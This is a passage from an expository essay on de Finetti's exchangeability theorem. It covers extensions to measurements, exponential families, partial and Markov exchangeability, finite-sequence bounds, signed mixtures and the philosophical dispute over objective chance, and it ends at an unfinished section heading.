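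Some condition is necessary, because Dubins and Freedman (1979), in *Exchangeable processes need not be mixtures of independent, identically distributed random variables*, constructed a separable metric space where the theorem fails. Such a space has the countable dense set but may have gaps. Alam explains that the proportion of observations falling in any single set of values converges with probability one, but there may be uncountably many such sets, and the limiting proportions may not add up over infinitely many of them as probabilities should. This problem does not arise on the real line, because the values of F at countably many cut-offs determine the rest. Alam also proves that the theorem holds in any Hausdorff space if the distribution of a single observation is Radon, which roughly means that compact sets carry almost all of its probability. The observations in the 1979 counterexample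 therefore cannot have a Radon distribution. Recorded measurements always do, so the counterexample does not affect ordinary statistics.

### What exchangeability leaves open

A textbook analysis of body weights usually assumes that they follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with unknown mean and variance. Exchangeability alone does not support this assumption, which amounts to a Q that gives probability one to the normal curves. Someone who prefers lopsided curves, or who spreads Q over every possible shape, has beliefs that are just as exchangeable. For tosses, exchangeability alone gives the likelihood θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k), because a single number describes any distribution over zero and one. For measurements, a normal family, or any other family with a finite list of parameters, has to come from further opinions that restrict F.

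Someone with no such opinions needs a prior over all distribution functions. De Finetti had described this possibility by 1935, but in 1972 Lindley still had to report that "the requisite tool is missing". Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026), in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough*, recount how the statistician Thomas Ferguson supplied it the following year. Ferguson wanted a prior that ruled out no shape in advance and gave a posterior that people could calculate. His Dirichlet process starts from a guess F₀ at the distribution and a number M, which expresses how many observations the guess is worth. For any division of the line into intervals, the unknown probabilities of those intervals follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that add up to one, whose parameters are M times the probabilities under F₀. Updating consists of adding one unit of weight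 at each observed value. If k of the first n measurements were at most x, the probability that the next one is at most x is

[M × F₀(x) + k] / (M + n).

With M = 2 and x at the median of F₀, this is (k + 1)/(n + 2), Laplace's rule of succession.

An awkward feature of the Dirichlet process is that it gives probability one to distributions concentrated on separate points. With M = 2 and a smooth F₀, the person must give probability 1/3 to the second weight being exactly equal to the first. Lijoi and colleagues explain that statisticians who want smooth distributions use the process to mix smooth curves, and that they use the repeated values to sort observations into clusters.

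### Rotations and the normal distribution

Stronger symmetries can reduce F to a familiar family. Suppose someone records a measuring instrument's errors, which may be positive or negative. Exchangeability gives the pair of errors (3, 4) the same probability density as (4, 3). Rotational symmetry gives that density to every pair whose squares add up to 25, including (5, 0) and (0, −5). These pairs all lie at the same distance from the origin. For n errors, rotational symmetry is the judgement that their joint density depends only on the sum of their squares.

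If a person's beliefs have this symmetry for every n, they are a mixture of i.i.d. normal distributions with mean zero, and Q is a belief about the mean square of the errors in a very long series. Poirier traces the result to work by Isaac Schoenberg in 1938, David Freedman in 1962 and John Kingman in 1972. It holds because, given the sum of squares of N errors, all points on a sphere in N dimensions are equally probable. When N is large, the first few errors then behave almost exactly like independent normal quantities, just as the first few balls from a large urn behave like independent tosses.

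Rotational symmetry is a much stronger opinion than exchangeability. For ten errors, it assigns the same density to one error of 10 and nine of zero as to ten errors of about 3.16 each. A person who thinks the instrument is usually accurate but occasionally slips will find the first pattern far more probable, and should reject the symmetry and therefore the normal model.

The symmetry also gives zero a special role, which suits errors but not body weights. Its centred form applies only to deviations from the sample average, and gives the same density to any two sets of deviations with the same sum of squares. Adrian Smith proved in 1981 that exchangeable beliefs with this property for every n are mixtures of normal distributions with unknown mean and variance. This is the textbook model, and Q is now a joint belief about the average and variance of a very large sample.

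### Lifetimes and the exponential distribution

Positive quantities, such as the lifetimes of lamps, allow a different symmetry. Suppose a person thinks that two lamps lasting 2 and 10 months are as probable as two lasting 6 months each, and in general that only the total matters. Moving months of life from one lamp to another then leaves the density unchanged. Bernardo and Smith call this origin invariance.

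The derivation of the model is short. Take any positive numbers a and b, and consider the event that the first lamp lasts more than a + b months and the second more than 0, which it certainly does. Moving b months from the first lamp to the second turns this into the event that the first lasts more than a and the second more than b. By the symmetry,

P(X₁ > a + b) = P(X₁ > a, X₂ > b).

The general theorem makes the lifetimes independent given F, and the symmetry carries over to each F in the mixture. Writing G(x) for the probability under F of lasting more than x months, the equation becomes

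G(a + b) = G(a) × G(b).

The only decreasing functions that satisfy this for all positive a and b have the form G(x) = e^(−θx). Every F in the mixture is therefore an exponential distribution, and 1/θ is the average lifetime in a very long series. Diaconis and Freedman (1987), in *A dozen de Finetti-style results in search of a theory*, reach the same model from the equivalent judgement that, given the lamps' total lifetime, all ways of dividing it among them have the same density.

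Exponential distributions are memoryless, so given θ, a lamp that has burned for a year is as likely as a new one to last another year. The person's own forecast depends on how long the lamp has burned, because survival is evidence about θ. Someone who gives equal weight to average lifetimes of 1 year and 10 years assigns a probability of 0.64 to a new lamp lasting a year, and 0.75 to a year-old lamp lasting another year.

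### From summaries to models

In each of these cases, a short summary of the data, called a sufficient statistic, contains everything relevant. In terms of observables, a person who knows the summary would not change any forecast on learning the individual results. For tosses, the summary consists of the number of tosses and the number of ones.

A person can also start from the summary and work towards the model. Suppose someone has exchangeable beliefs about the weekly number of accidents at a factory and judges that only the total matters for forecasts. The person must also say how a known total is likely to be spread over the weeks. The table gives two opinions about three accidents in two weeks.

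| Accidents in week 1 and week 2 | Each accident equally likely to fall in either week | All splits equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2, 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 1, 2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If the first opinion holds for every total and every number of weeks, the person's beliefs are a mixture of Poisson distributions. The second opinion, extended in the same way, gives a mixture of geometric distributions, under which accidents bunch together more. Both models have the same sufficient statistic, so choosing between them also requires an opinion about how a given total is spread over the weeks.

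Both models are exponential families, which have densities of the form

f(y) = a(y) e^(ψy − b(ψ)).

Here a(y) is a fixed function, ψ is the parameter, and b(ψ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The opinion about the spread supplies a(y), which is 1/y! for the Poisson model and 1 for the geometric. Bernardo and Smith sketch why the rest follows. Suppose that, given a total of s over two weeks, the probability of y accidents in the first week is proportional to a(y) × a(s − y). Every distribution f in the mixture must spread the total in the same way, so f(y) × f(s − y) is also proportional to a(y) × a(s − y). Let u(y) be the logarithm of f(y)/a(y), minus its value at y = 0. Then

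u(y) + u(s − y) = u(s),

and this holds only if u is a straight line, u(y) = ψy. Undoing the logarithm gives the exponential family. If the sufficient statistic is a sum of squares instead of a plain total, x² takes the place of y and the same form yields the normal distribution with mean zero.

Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman had obtained a converse in the 1930s. Under certain regularity conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic that stays the same length however much data comes in. The uniform distribution from 0 to an unknown θ is an exception, since its largest observation is sufficient. It does not meet the conditions because the range of possible data depends on θ.

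| Further judgement, for every n | Model given the parameter | Q is a belief about the long-run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sum of squares matters | Normal with mean 0 | Mean square |
| Only the sum of squares matters for deviations from the average | Normal | Average and variance |
| Only the total matters (positive measurements) | Exponential | Average |
| Given the total, each event falls in any period with equal probability | Poisson | Average |
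| Given the total, all splits are equally probable (counts) | Geometric | Average |
| Given the maximum, the other values spread evenly below it | Uniform from 0 to θ | Maximum |

Bernardo and Smith claim no special status for any of these judgements, and they accept that people usually choose a model for less formal reasons, such as a graph of the data, experience with similar problems or a scientific theory. The results still help these people see which opinions about observables their model implies, so that they can examine those opinions and perhaps reject them.

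### Two kinds of pin

Exchangeability can also be too strong an assumption, as in the earlier example of a metal pin and a plastic-coated one. In 1938, de Finetti studied beliefs suited to such cases and called them partially exchangeable. Under partial exchangeability, rearranging the metal results among themselves, and separately the plastic results among themselves, doesn't change the joint probability. This condition is stronger than each series being exchangeable by itself. If the plastic pin always landed the same way as the metal one, each series could be exchangeable, but rearranging only one of them could turn a possible outcome into an impossible one.

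With k₁ ones in n₁ metal tosses and k₂ ones in n₂ plastic tosses, the representation is

∫∫ θ₁^k₁ (1 − θ₁)^(n₁ − k₁) × θ₂^k₂ (1 − θ₂)^(n₂ − k₂) dQ(θ₁, θ₂).

There are now two parameters, and Q describes how the person thinks they are related. Suppose that each pin's θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and that one toss of the metal pin lands point up.

| Belief about the two pins | Next metal toss lands point up | Next plastic toss lands point up |
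|---|---|---|
| θ₁ and θ₂ are unrelated | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| θ₁ = θ₂ with probability 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| θ₁ = θ₂ for certain | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The first row allows no learning from one pin to the other, and the last row is full exchangeability. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, de Finetti understood reasoning from analogy as having beliefs like those in the middle row. After many tosses of the plastic pin, its own record dominates the forecast and the analogy has little influence. De Finetti also considered beliefs that are only approximately exchangeable. Diaconis (2023) reviews this work and de Finetti's advice on choosing priors in *Approximate exchangeability and de Finetti priors in 2022*.

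### Several laboratories and a second layer

Bernardo and Smith describe several laboratories that measure the same property of a substance by different procedures. Measurements from one laboratory may be exchangeable, with centred rotational symmetry, while measurements from different laboratories are not. Laboratory i then has its own parameter μᵢ, the long-run average of its measurements. Partial exchangeability does not restrict how Q relates these averages to one another.

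Often the person knows nothing that distinguishes the laboratories beforehand, and so regards μ₁, μ₂, … as exchangeable too. If the laboratories could belong to an unending series of similar ones, the general theorem applies a second time, now to the averages. They are independent draws from some distribution G, and the person has a belief about G. The result is a hierarchical prior, with three layers:

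- given μᵢ, the measurements from laboratory i are independent and normal with mean μᵢ;
- given G, the averages μ₁, μ₂, … are independent and follow G;
- G has a distribution of its own.

If the averages also have centred rotational symmetry, G is normal with an unknown mean m and variance τ². Both have a meaning in terms of measurements too, since m is the overall average across a great many laboratories and τ² is the variance of the laboratories' long-run averages.

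The second layer lets each laboratory's results inform the estimates for the others. Suppose for simplicity that m = 10, τ² = 1, and single measurements within a laboratory have variance 4. If one laboratory's first four measurements average 12, that average has a variance of 4/4 = 1 around μᵢ, the same as the variance of μᵢ around m, so the estimate of μᵢ is 11, halfway between m and the average. After a hundred measurements that average 12, the estimate is 11.92. In practice m and τ² are unknown, and the person learns about them from all the laboratories.

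By the same reasoning, someone can think that the groups differ while having no idea which will be higher. The reasoning does not apply if they know, for example, that one laboratory has much older equipment, because the averages are then no longer exchangeable.

### When the last result matters

A third kind of partial exchangeability concerns order within a single series. Wet days tend to follow wet days, so a person forecasting rain will take the order of past weather into account. The person may still think that the probability of a sequence depends only on its first day and the number of steps of each kind from one day to the next. With 1 for wet and 0 for dry, the sequences 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 both start dry and contain one step each from dry to dry, dry to wet, wet to wet and wet to dry, so they get the same probability. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has as many wet days but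 different steps, so its probability may differ.

The corresponding model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next result depends only on the present one. For wet and dry days, the parameter is a pair of probabilities, that of rain after a dry day and that of rain after a wet day. Poirier notes that Freedman proved a representation theorem in 1962 for stationary series, whose probabilities don't depend on when observation starts. In *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (1980), Diaconis and Freedman removed the requirement of stationarity. They showed that if a series is certain to keep returning to its starting state, beliefs about it are a mixture of Markov chains exactly when they have this symmetry.

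The theorem covers the earlier forecaster who gave every toss a probability of 2/3 of repeating the last result. No Q over a single θ can represent those beliefs, but a Q over Markov chains can, if it puts all its weight on one chain. This forecaster never revises the 2/3, whereas someone with a more spread-out Q would revise it as repeats and changes came in.

The condition about returning is essential. For example, someone might be certain that a machine will work for exactly three days and then stay broken. This belief satisfies the symmetry, because no other sequence has the same starting state and the same number of each kind of step. But no mixture of Markov chains can express it, because a chain that can go from working to broken after the third day has the same probability of doing so after the first.

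## Finite sequences, 1977 to the present: whether the argument needs infinitely many observations

All the representation theorems so far assume an infinite sequence of observations, but real sequences are finite. A drawing pin wears out, a factory ships a batch of definite size, and a country has a limited number of voters. De Finetti wanted statistics to be about things people can observe, so his theorem would be a poor foundation if the parameter and its prior existed only for sequences that nobody can complete.

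### Two tosses that must differ

Suppose someone is certain that two results will differ and gives each order a probability of one half. A person would have these beliefs about drawing both balls from an urn that holds one marked 1 and one marked 0. They are coherent, and they are exchangeable because 1, 0 and 0, 1 have the same probability. If a mixing distribution Q existed for them, it would have to satisfy

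P(1, 1) = ∫ θ² dQ(θ) = 0 and P(0, 0) = ∫ (1 − θ)² dQ(θ) = 0.

Since θ² is positive everywhere except at θ = 0, the first equation holds only if Q puts all its weight at 0, while the second requires all the weight to be at 1. No distribution can satisfy both, so these beliefs cannot be represented by a prior on a parameter.

The example comes from *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability* (Diaconis, 1977), which explains the failure geometrically. Three numbers describe exchangeable beliefs about two tosses: the probabilities of two ones, of two zeros, and of one of each. They add up to one, so each set of beliefs is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one of the three outcomes. The i.i.d. beliefs lie on a curve from the "two ones" corner to the "two zeros" corner. The curve bends only halfway towards the third corner, because independent tosses with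 a common θ never give "one of each" a probability above one half. Mixtures of i.i.d. beliefs fill the region between the curve and the straight side joining its ends, which is two thirds of the triangle's area. The belief that the two tosses must differ is the third corner, well outside that region.

With more tosses, the mixtures take up a smaller share of the corresponding figure, falling from 30% for three tosses to 9% for four and 2% for five. These are shares of a geometrical figure, not of the opinions people actually hold. Most people's beliefs about a drawing pin probably fall in or very near the part that mixtures cover.

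### How far a sequence can extend

A finite exchangeable sequence is extendible if it can be part of a longer exchangeable one. Bernardo and Smith call it N-extendible if the longer sequence can have N members, so infinite exchangeability requires N-extendibility for every N. The two tosses that must differ cannot be extended even to three. Every pair of results in an exchangeable sequence has the same joint distribution, so all three results would have to differ from one another, which is impossible with only two possible values.

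Bernardo and Smith give a similar example with three variables, exactly two of which always equal 1. The sequences (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) each have probability 1/3. If a fourth variable could be added so that all four were exchangeable, any three of them would have to contain exactly two ones. Leaving out the zero among the first three gives two ones and the new variable, so the new variable must be 0. Leaving out one of the ones gives a zero, a one and the new variable, so the new variable must be 1. It can't be both, so no fourth variable can be added.

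Correlation gives a general limit on length. Let N exchangeable variables each have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum is

Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

A variance cannot be negative, so

ρ ≥ −1/(N − 1).

The two tosses that must differ have a correlation of −1, and the three variables with exactly two ones have a correlation of −1/2, the lowest values possible for N = 2 and N = 3. Exchangeable variables reach this limit when their sum is fixed, as when someone empties an urn of known composition. Even a correlation of −0.01 limits an exchangeable sequence to 101 members.

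An infinite sequence must satisfy the inequality for every N, so its correlation cannot be negative. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, get the same result from the mixture, since for zeros and ones the covariance of two observations is the variance of θ under Q, which cannot be negative.

An exchangeable sequence can have a correlation of zero or more between results and still be impossible to extend. Suppose a person gives probability 1/4 to each of the sequences 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two results are independent, so their correlation is zero. But the number of ones is always even, and in a longer exchangeable sequence this would have to hold for every three results. Replacing one member of a triple with a fourth result would have to keep the number of ones even, so those two results would have to be equal. All four results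 would therefore be equal, and they would have to be zeros because three ones make an odd number. This contradicts the original beliefs, which give 000 a probability of only 1/4.

When tosses are recorded as zeros and ones, beliefs about n tosses are N-extendible if and only if they match the first n draws from an urn of N balls whose composition may be uncertain. *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures* (2015) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for much more general observations.

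People can often judge extendibility without calculation. Someone who regards ten tosses of a pin as exchangeable would usually say the same of a thousand tosses. But if someone knows that exactly three of the twelve fuses in a box are faulty, they cannot extend those beliefs to a thirteenth fuse, because the box holds only twelve.

### The size of the error

Most applications lie between these extremes: the observations belong to a long but finite exchangeable sequence. Diaconis showed that beliefs about a fixed number of observations are then almost a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, with an error that shrinks like 1/N. Diaconis and David Freedman made this precise three years later in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). They measured the error by the variation distance,

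‖P − P′‖ = 2 × the largest value of |P(A) − P′(A)| over all events A,

which runs from 0 to 2. If n observations belong to an exchangeable sequence of N, and each takes one of c possible values, some mixture of i.i.d. sequences lies within

2cn/N

of the person's beliefs about the n observations. For observations with infinitely many possible values, the bound is n(n − 1)/N.

For ten tosses out of a possible thousand, c = 2 and the bound is 2 × 2 × 10/1000 = 0.04. The definition of distance includes a factor of 2, so the mixture's probability for any event differs from the person's own by at most 0.02. For ten measurements out of a thousand, the bound is 0.09, or 0.045 for any one event. Some later papers leave the 2 out of the definition, which makes the first bound cn/N.

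Like Khinchin's argument, the proof compares draws with and without replacement from an urn holding the N results. The mixing distribution is the person's distribution for the composition of the urn, and it is the same for every n up to N. When all the balls are different, the two ways of drawing differ only if a ball is drawn twice. The probability of a repeat in ten draws with replacement from a thousand balls is 0.044, just under the bound of 0.045.

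For zeros and ones, the actual error is often much smaller. If the urn holds 500 ones and 500 zeros, ten draws contain four, five or six ones with probability 0.659 without replacement and 0.656 with replacement. No other event has a larger difference between the two probabilities.

In the worst cases, however, the rates at which the error grows cannot be improved. Ten tickets drawn without replacement from a thousand numbered ones are certain to be different, while i.i.d. draws from any fixed distribution might repeat. Any mixture of i.i.d. distributions will therefore get the probability of at least one event wrong by 0.044 or more. When an urn holds balls of only two colours, the error grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of balls drawn, as *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) explains when restating the 1980 lower bound.

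Recent work has reduced the constants and changed the measure of error. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement*, use relative entropy, which is the average, under the exact probabilities, of the logarithm of the exact probability divided by the approximate one. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. By combining a result about urns that A. J. Stam published in 1978 with the convexity of relative entropy, they obtain the bound

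(c − 1)n(n − 1) / [2(N − 1)(N − n + 1)].

For ten tosses out of a thousand this comes to 0.000045. By Pinsker's inequality, a relative entropy of D limits the error for any one event to √(D/2), which here is 0.0048, about a quarter of the 1980 bound of 0.02. An earlier bound in relative entropy gave 3.5 for the same case, which is too large to be useful.

The same three mathematicians reviewed the subject a few months later. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, prove a bound for observations of any kind, which does not depend on the number of possible values:

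−log(1 − n(n − 1)/(2N)), provided that n(n − 1) < 2N.

For ten observations out of a thousand, the bound is 0.046. It can hardly be improved, because the numbered tickets have a relative entropy of at least 0.045 from every mixture.

These finite theorems hold without any condition on the space of possible observations. Gavalakis and colleagues repeat a remark from 1980 that this is curious, because the infinite theorem needs a condition and fails on some strange spaces. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* states in its abstract that the finite bounds imply the most general forms of de Finetti's theorem known at the time. A finitist can therefore start from the finite result and treat the infinite one as its limit.

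Bernardo and Smith find the bounds "somewhat comforting". They conclude that if a person judges the data extendible to some large N, replacing N by infinity causes no important distortion. This conclusion is reasonable for a poll of a thousand voters in a large country, but it gives little help when the data make up a sizeable part of the whole sequence. Kerns and Székely point out that the general bound soon becomes uninformative for sequences with even a slight negative correlation. With N = 100, the bound allows an error of more than one half for thirteen observations.

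The bounds apply to probabilities assigned before the data come in. An error of 0.02 matters little for an event with probability 0.5, but it could triple the probability of an event with probability 0.01. A conditional probability is the ratio of two such probabilities, so after a surprising result, the mixture's forecasts could differ from the person's own by more than the bound.

### Exact representations with urns and negative weights

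The finite urn representation from Khinchin's proof is exact, so it can be used instead of an approximation. For the two tosses that must differ, all the probability is on the urn with one 1 and one 0. With more than two possible values, the counts of each value replace the number of 1s. *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem'* (2015) works directly with finite sequences in this way, using the fact that the probability of a sequence depends only on the histogram of its results.

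Draws from the urns are not independent, and much of the convenience of the usual models comes from independence. Mixtures of i.i.d. sequences can still be used if the weights may be negative. For the tosses that must differ, Kerns and Székely put weight −1/2 on θ = 0, weight 2 on θ = 1/2 and weight −1/2 on θ = 1.

| Result | From θ = 0 | From θ = 1/2 | From θ = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 × 1/4 | −1/2 | 0 |
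| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 × 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 × 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | −1/2 | 2 × 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to one, and the totals are the person's exact probabilities.

Such weights always exist, and showing this takes only linear algebra. Exchangeable beliefs about n tosses consist of n + 1 numbers, one for each possible count. The i.i.d. probabilities for n + 1 different values of θ are linearly independent, so some combination of them produces any n + 1 numbers, though its coefficients may be negative. The physicist Edwin Jaynes published the result for zeros and ones in 1986, and Kerns and Székely extended it to observations of any kind. They note that Claude Dellacherie and Paul-André Meyer had already sketched a proof for real numbers in a 1982 textbook, credited it to Pierre Cartier and dismissed the result as a luxury. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable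 random vectors* (Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan, 2014) gives a shorter proof, and *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* (2016) covers cases like the metal and plastic pins, where order is irrelevant only within groups.

Negative weights can't be a prior in the sense of someone's degrees of belief about θ, since no coherent person would make a bet corresponding to a weight of −1/2 on a hypothesis. The weights are also not unique, as Janson and colleagues emphasise, so they give no definite account of what the person believes about θ. For example, weights of −2, 5 and −2 on θ = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 give the same probabilities for the two tosses as the weights in the table, though the two sets have only θ = 1/2 in common.

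Kerns and Székely nevertheless use a signed mixture in place of a prior, and prove that under certain conditions the posterior still converges to the true value of a parameter. They concede that this may only replace one conceptual difficulty with another, and describe it as a mathematical technique for justifying what statisticians already do. The justification seems weak for negatively correlated beliefs, which need it most, because the proof keeps the weights fixed while the number of observations grows without limit, and such beliefs cannot be extended to infinitely many observations.

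Their second application is in physics. Two electrons cannot occupy the same quantum state, so if two electrons share two available states, they behave exactly like the tosses that must differ. With d states the correlation is −1/(d − 1), which rules out an ordinary mixture of independent particles. A signed mixture reproduces the probabilities, but Kerns and Székely expressly decline to give the negative weights any physical meaning. More recently, Velkey and Orbanz (2025), in *Finite Exchangeability, Ergodic Decomposition and Exponential Families*, recover a representation for finite sequences and connect exchangeability with distributions of maximum entropy. They also apply their method to finite graphs.

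### A parameter that someone can count

The urn representation changes what the prior is about. Suppose a factory ships a batch of 40 lamps and an inspector tests ten of them. The unknown quantity is the proportion of the 40 that work, which anyone can find by testing the rest. The inspector's prior is an ordinary opinion about a count, like an opinion about the number of people in a room. The inspector doesn't have to assume an objective chance or a limiting frequency to hold it.

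Several Italian statisticians have developed this idea into a finitary approach to Bayesian inference. *Quantitative Comparisons Between Finitary Posterior Distributions and Bayesian Posterior Distributions* (Bassetti, 2008) starts from de Finetti's requirement that one could, at least in theory, find out whether a hypothesis about a parameter is true. A hypothesis about a limit of infinitely many observations may not meet this requirement. The finitary approach therefore replaces the limit with the empirical distribution of N observations, all of which a person could in principle record. Earlier papers by Bassetti and Pier Giovanni Bissiri had constructed particular exchangeable distributions for such problems.

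The finitary estimate of an average is easy to relate to the usual one. After n observations out of N, the best estimate under squared error is

(n/N) × the average so far + (1 − n/N) × the usual Bayesian estimate.

The inspector already knows about the lamps in the first term and only needs to forecast those in the second. Suppose eight of the ten tested lamps work and the inspector follows Laplace's rule. The usual estimate is 9/12 = 0.75, so the inspector expects 22.5 of the remaining 30 lamps to work, for a total of 30.5 out of 40. The table shows how the answer depends on the size of the batch.

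| Lamps in the batch | Estimated proportion that work | Standard deviation of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.775 | 0.089 |
| 40 | 0.763 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 0.751 | 0.120 |
| Unending | 0.750 | 0.120 |

Once the inspector has tested the whole batch, the estimate is the observed proportion and the prior no longer matters. The usual posterior would still have a standard deviation of 0.12, because it concerns lamps outside the batch, which may never exist. For a batch of a thousand, the two analyses are almost identical.

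Bassetti also proves a limit on the distance between the whole posterior distributions. He measures it by pairing values from one distribution with values from the other so that the average gap between them is as small as possible. For observations in k categories, the distance is at most

k / (4√(N − n)) + n/N.

The bound is 0.026 for ten tosses out of a thousand, whatever the results were, and 0.34 for ten out of 40, which is too loose to be informative. The first term shrinks only like 1/√N, much more slowly than the error in the 1980 bound, because the proportion of ones in a finite sequence varies even when θ is known. If a person is certain that θ = 0.5, their usual posterior is concentrated on 0.5, but they still expect the proportion of ones in a thousand tosses to differ from 0.5 by a percentage point or so.

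This comparison still assumes infinite exchangeability and changes only the quantity of interest, so it reassures someone who accepts an infinite sequence as a convenience but wants conclusions about a finite part of it. Someone whose beliefs cannot be extended beyond the batch must use the urn representation directly, with a prior over the possible counts.

The finitary parameter suits lamps and voters better than drawing pins, because a batch has a definite size and a pin has no natural total number of tosses. Bernardo and Smith accept that an upper limit should always exist in principle, but add that any particular figure may be difficult to specify or arbitrary. The choice of limit affects what the parameter is. For someone who always forecasts one half, the proportion of ones in the first thousand tosses will typically differ from the proportion in the first ten thousand by 0.01 or 0.02.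 Both proportions are observable, and there is no more reason to call one of them the pin's θ than the other.

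## The dispute over objective chance, 1954 to 1984

Someone who believes that a drawing pin has an objective chance of landing point up can accept all of these theorems, because they describe only the form that symmetric beliefs must take. From the 1950s, however, several writers used de Finetti's original theorem to argue that probability theory does not need such a chance, and de Finetti went on to deny that it exists. Those who believed in chance replied that this conclusion does not follow, and that chance may be what makes the symmetry reasonable.

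### Savage's translation of unknown probabilities

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) discusses the puzzle of the unknown probability as an objection to his own subjective view. People are supposed to know their own degrees of belief, so critics concluded that the subjective view cannot even express one of the most ordinary problems in statistics, estimating an unknown probability from repeated trials. Savage admits that this might tempt someone to adopt a theory with both chances and degrees of belief, but he answers that de Finetti's theorem makes it unnecessary to add chances.

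Savage illustrates the translation with a statistician who does not know a coin's probability of heads but is sure that it is at most 1/2. In terms of belief alone, this statistician regards the tosses as exchangeable, with a Q that puts all its weight on values of θ from 0 to 1/2. An equivalent statement about observable results is that, for every n, the statistician's probability of n heads in a row is at most 1/2ⁿ. This holds because the average of θⁿ cannot exceed 1/2ⁿ if no value of θ exceeds 1/2. Conversely, if Q gave just 1% of its weight to values of 0.6 or more, the probability of n heads in a row would be at least 0.01 × 0.6ⁿ, which is greater than 1/2ⁿ from the 26th toss onwards.

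Savage does not object to people talking about unknown probabilities if they treat such phrases as "suggestive abbreviations". He uses the language of objective probability himself when he reports that long experiments with coins and dice have always revealed some bias. His "tentative view" is that science needs only the personal concept of probability, and he notes that he has not argued against the possibility of defining a useful objective one. His target is the argument that nobody could make sense of a coin with an unknown probability of heads without an objective concept of probability. This argument was typical of people who held, as Rudolf Carnap and Ernest Nagel did, that inference requires two concepts of probability. The theorem undermines this argument but not other reasons for believing in chance.

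### De Finetti from 1950 to 1974

De Finetti had offered his opponents a compromise at a symposium in Berkeley in 1950. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, de Finetti (1951) said that some statisticians wanted to draw conclusions from data without any prior, while others wanted priors that reason alone could justify. He thought neither group could have what it wanted, but both had methods worth keeping. If a prior expresses "one's own belief, which cannot be unknown to oneself", then Bayes's rule always applies, and nobody has to ask whether the right prior exists or how to discover it.

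Statistical tests designed to make few errors whatever the value of the parameter can also be kept if they are reinterpreted. De Finetti suggested reading "whatever the value of the parameter" as "whatever opinion anyone has about the parameter". The tests then help people with different priors agree on a decision rule. One rule is better than another for a group if every member expects a smaller loss from it. De Finetti warned that a bad rule could have a low overall error rate. For example, an inspector who receives only defective objects and accepts every hundredth one is wrong 1% of the time, but every object accepted is defective.

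This compromise kept his opponents' methods but not their belief in chance. De Finetti said that in the textbook case of an event with an unknown constant probability, the trials are only exchangeable. They are not independent, and the probability is not constant. With the two-valued pin, for example, one point-up landing raises the tosser's probability of another from 0.5 to 0.68. The probability is constant and the trials are independent only within each term of the mixture, where θ is fixed at 0.2 or 0.8.

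By 1974 de Finetti was less conciliatory. In the preface to the English edition of his *Theory of Probability*, he printed in capital letters his thesis that "probability does not exist", and compared belief in objective probability with belief in phlogiston and witches. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)*, a blog post by the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, reproduces a later part of the preface. In it, de Finetti rejects the classical idea that a physical symmetry, such as a die's, obliges people to give its outcomes equal probabilities. He says instead that a symmetry matters, in a person's opinion, if it leads that person to assign equal probabilities.

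De Finetti also describes the theorem in this preface as a bridge between his approach and the older ones. He calls the objective definitions of probability "useless per se" but accepts them as "auxiliary devices" within the subjective theory. Even at his most radical, he kept his opponents' formulas and rejected only the belief that θ stands for something real. Wagenmakers remarks that the theorem seems to state the obvious, and wonders whether it matters mainly to people who are not already Bayesians. In this dispute it did, because people who already used parameters could learn from it that doing so did not commit them to objective chances.

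### From "not needed" to "does not exist"

The argument against chance can be set out in six steps:

1. A person's probabilities are degrees of belief, and reason requires only that they be coherent.
2. When people speak of repeated trials with an unknown chance, they regard the trials as an exchangeable series that could continue without end.
3. By the theorem, their beliefs about the results are the same as those of someone who thinks that the trials are independent given an unknown chance, with Q as the prior over that chance.
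4. People can therefore make the same forecasts, and learn from results in the same way, without believing in chance.
5. Nobody should believe in a quantity that no one could observe and that science can do without.
6. Therefore, objective chance does not exist.

Savage stops at step 4. The theorem proves step 3 but does not support step 5, which moves from "chance is not needed to represent these beliefs" to "there is no chance". Step 5 expresses a general philosophical principle, which de Finetti had other reasons to accept. In 1937 he had dismissed hypotheses about a misshapen coin's probability because no inspection could decide between them. Someone who rejects this standard can accept the first four steps and still believe in chance.

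Similarly, eclipses recur in a cycle of about eighteen years, so a person can predict many of them from a table of past dates without mentioning the Moon's orbit. This success does not suggest that the Moon has no orbit. The parallel is imperfect because people can observe the Moon in other ways, and an opponent of chance will say that this difference is decisive. But that reply relies on step 5, not on the theorem.

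Tosses of the pin cannot settle the dispute either. If a believer in objective chance has a prior Q over its value, and a follower of de Finetti uses the same Q as a mixing distribution, they agree on the probability of every possible sequence of results.

### Braithwaite, Hintikka and Kyburg

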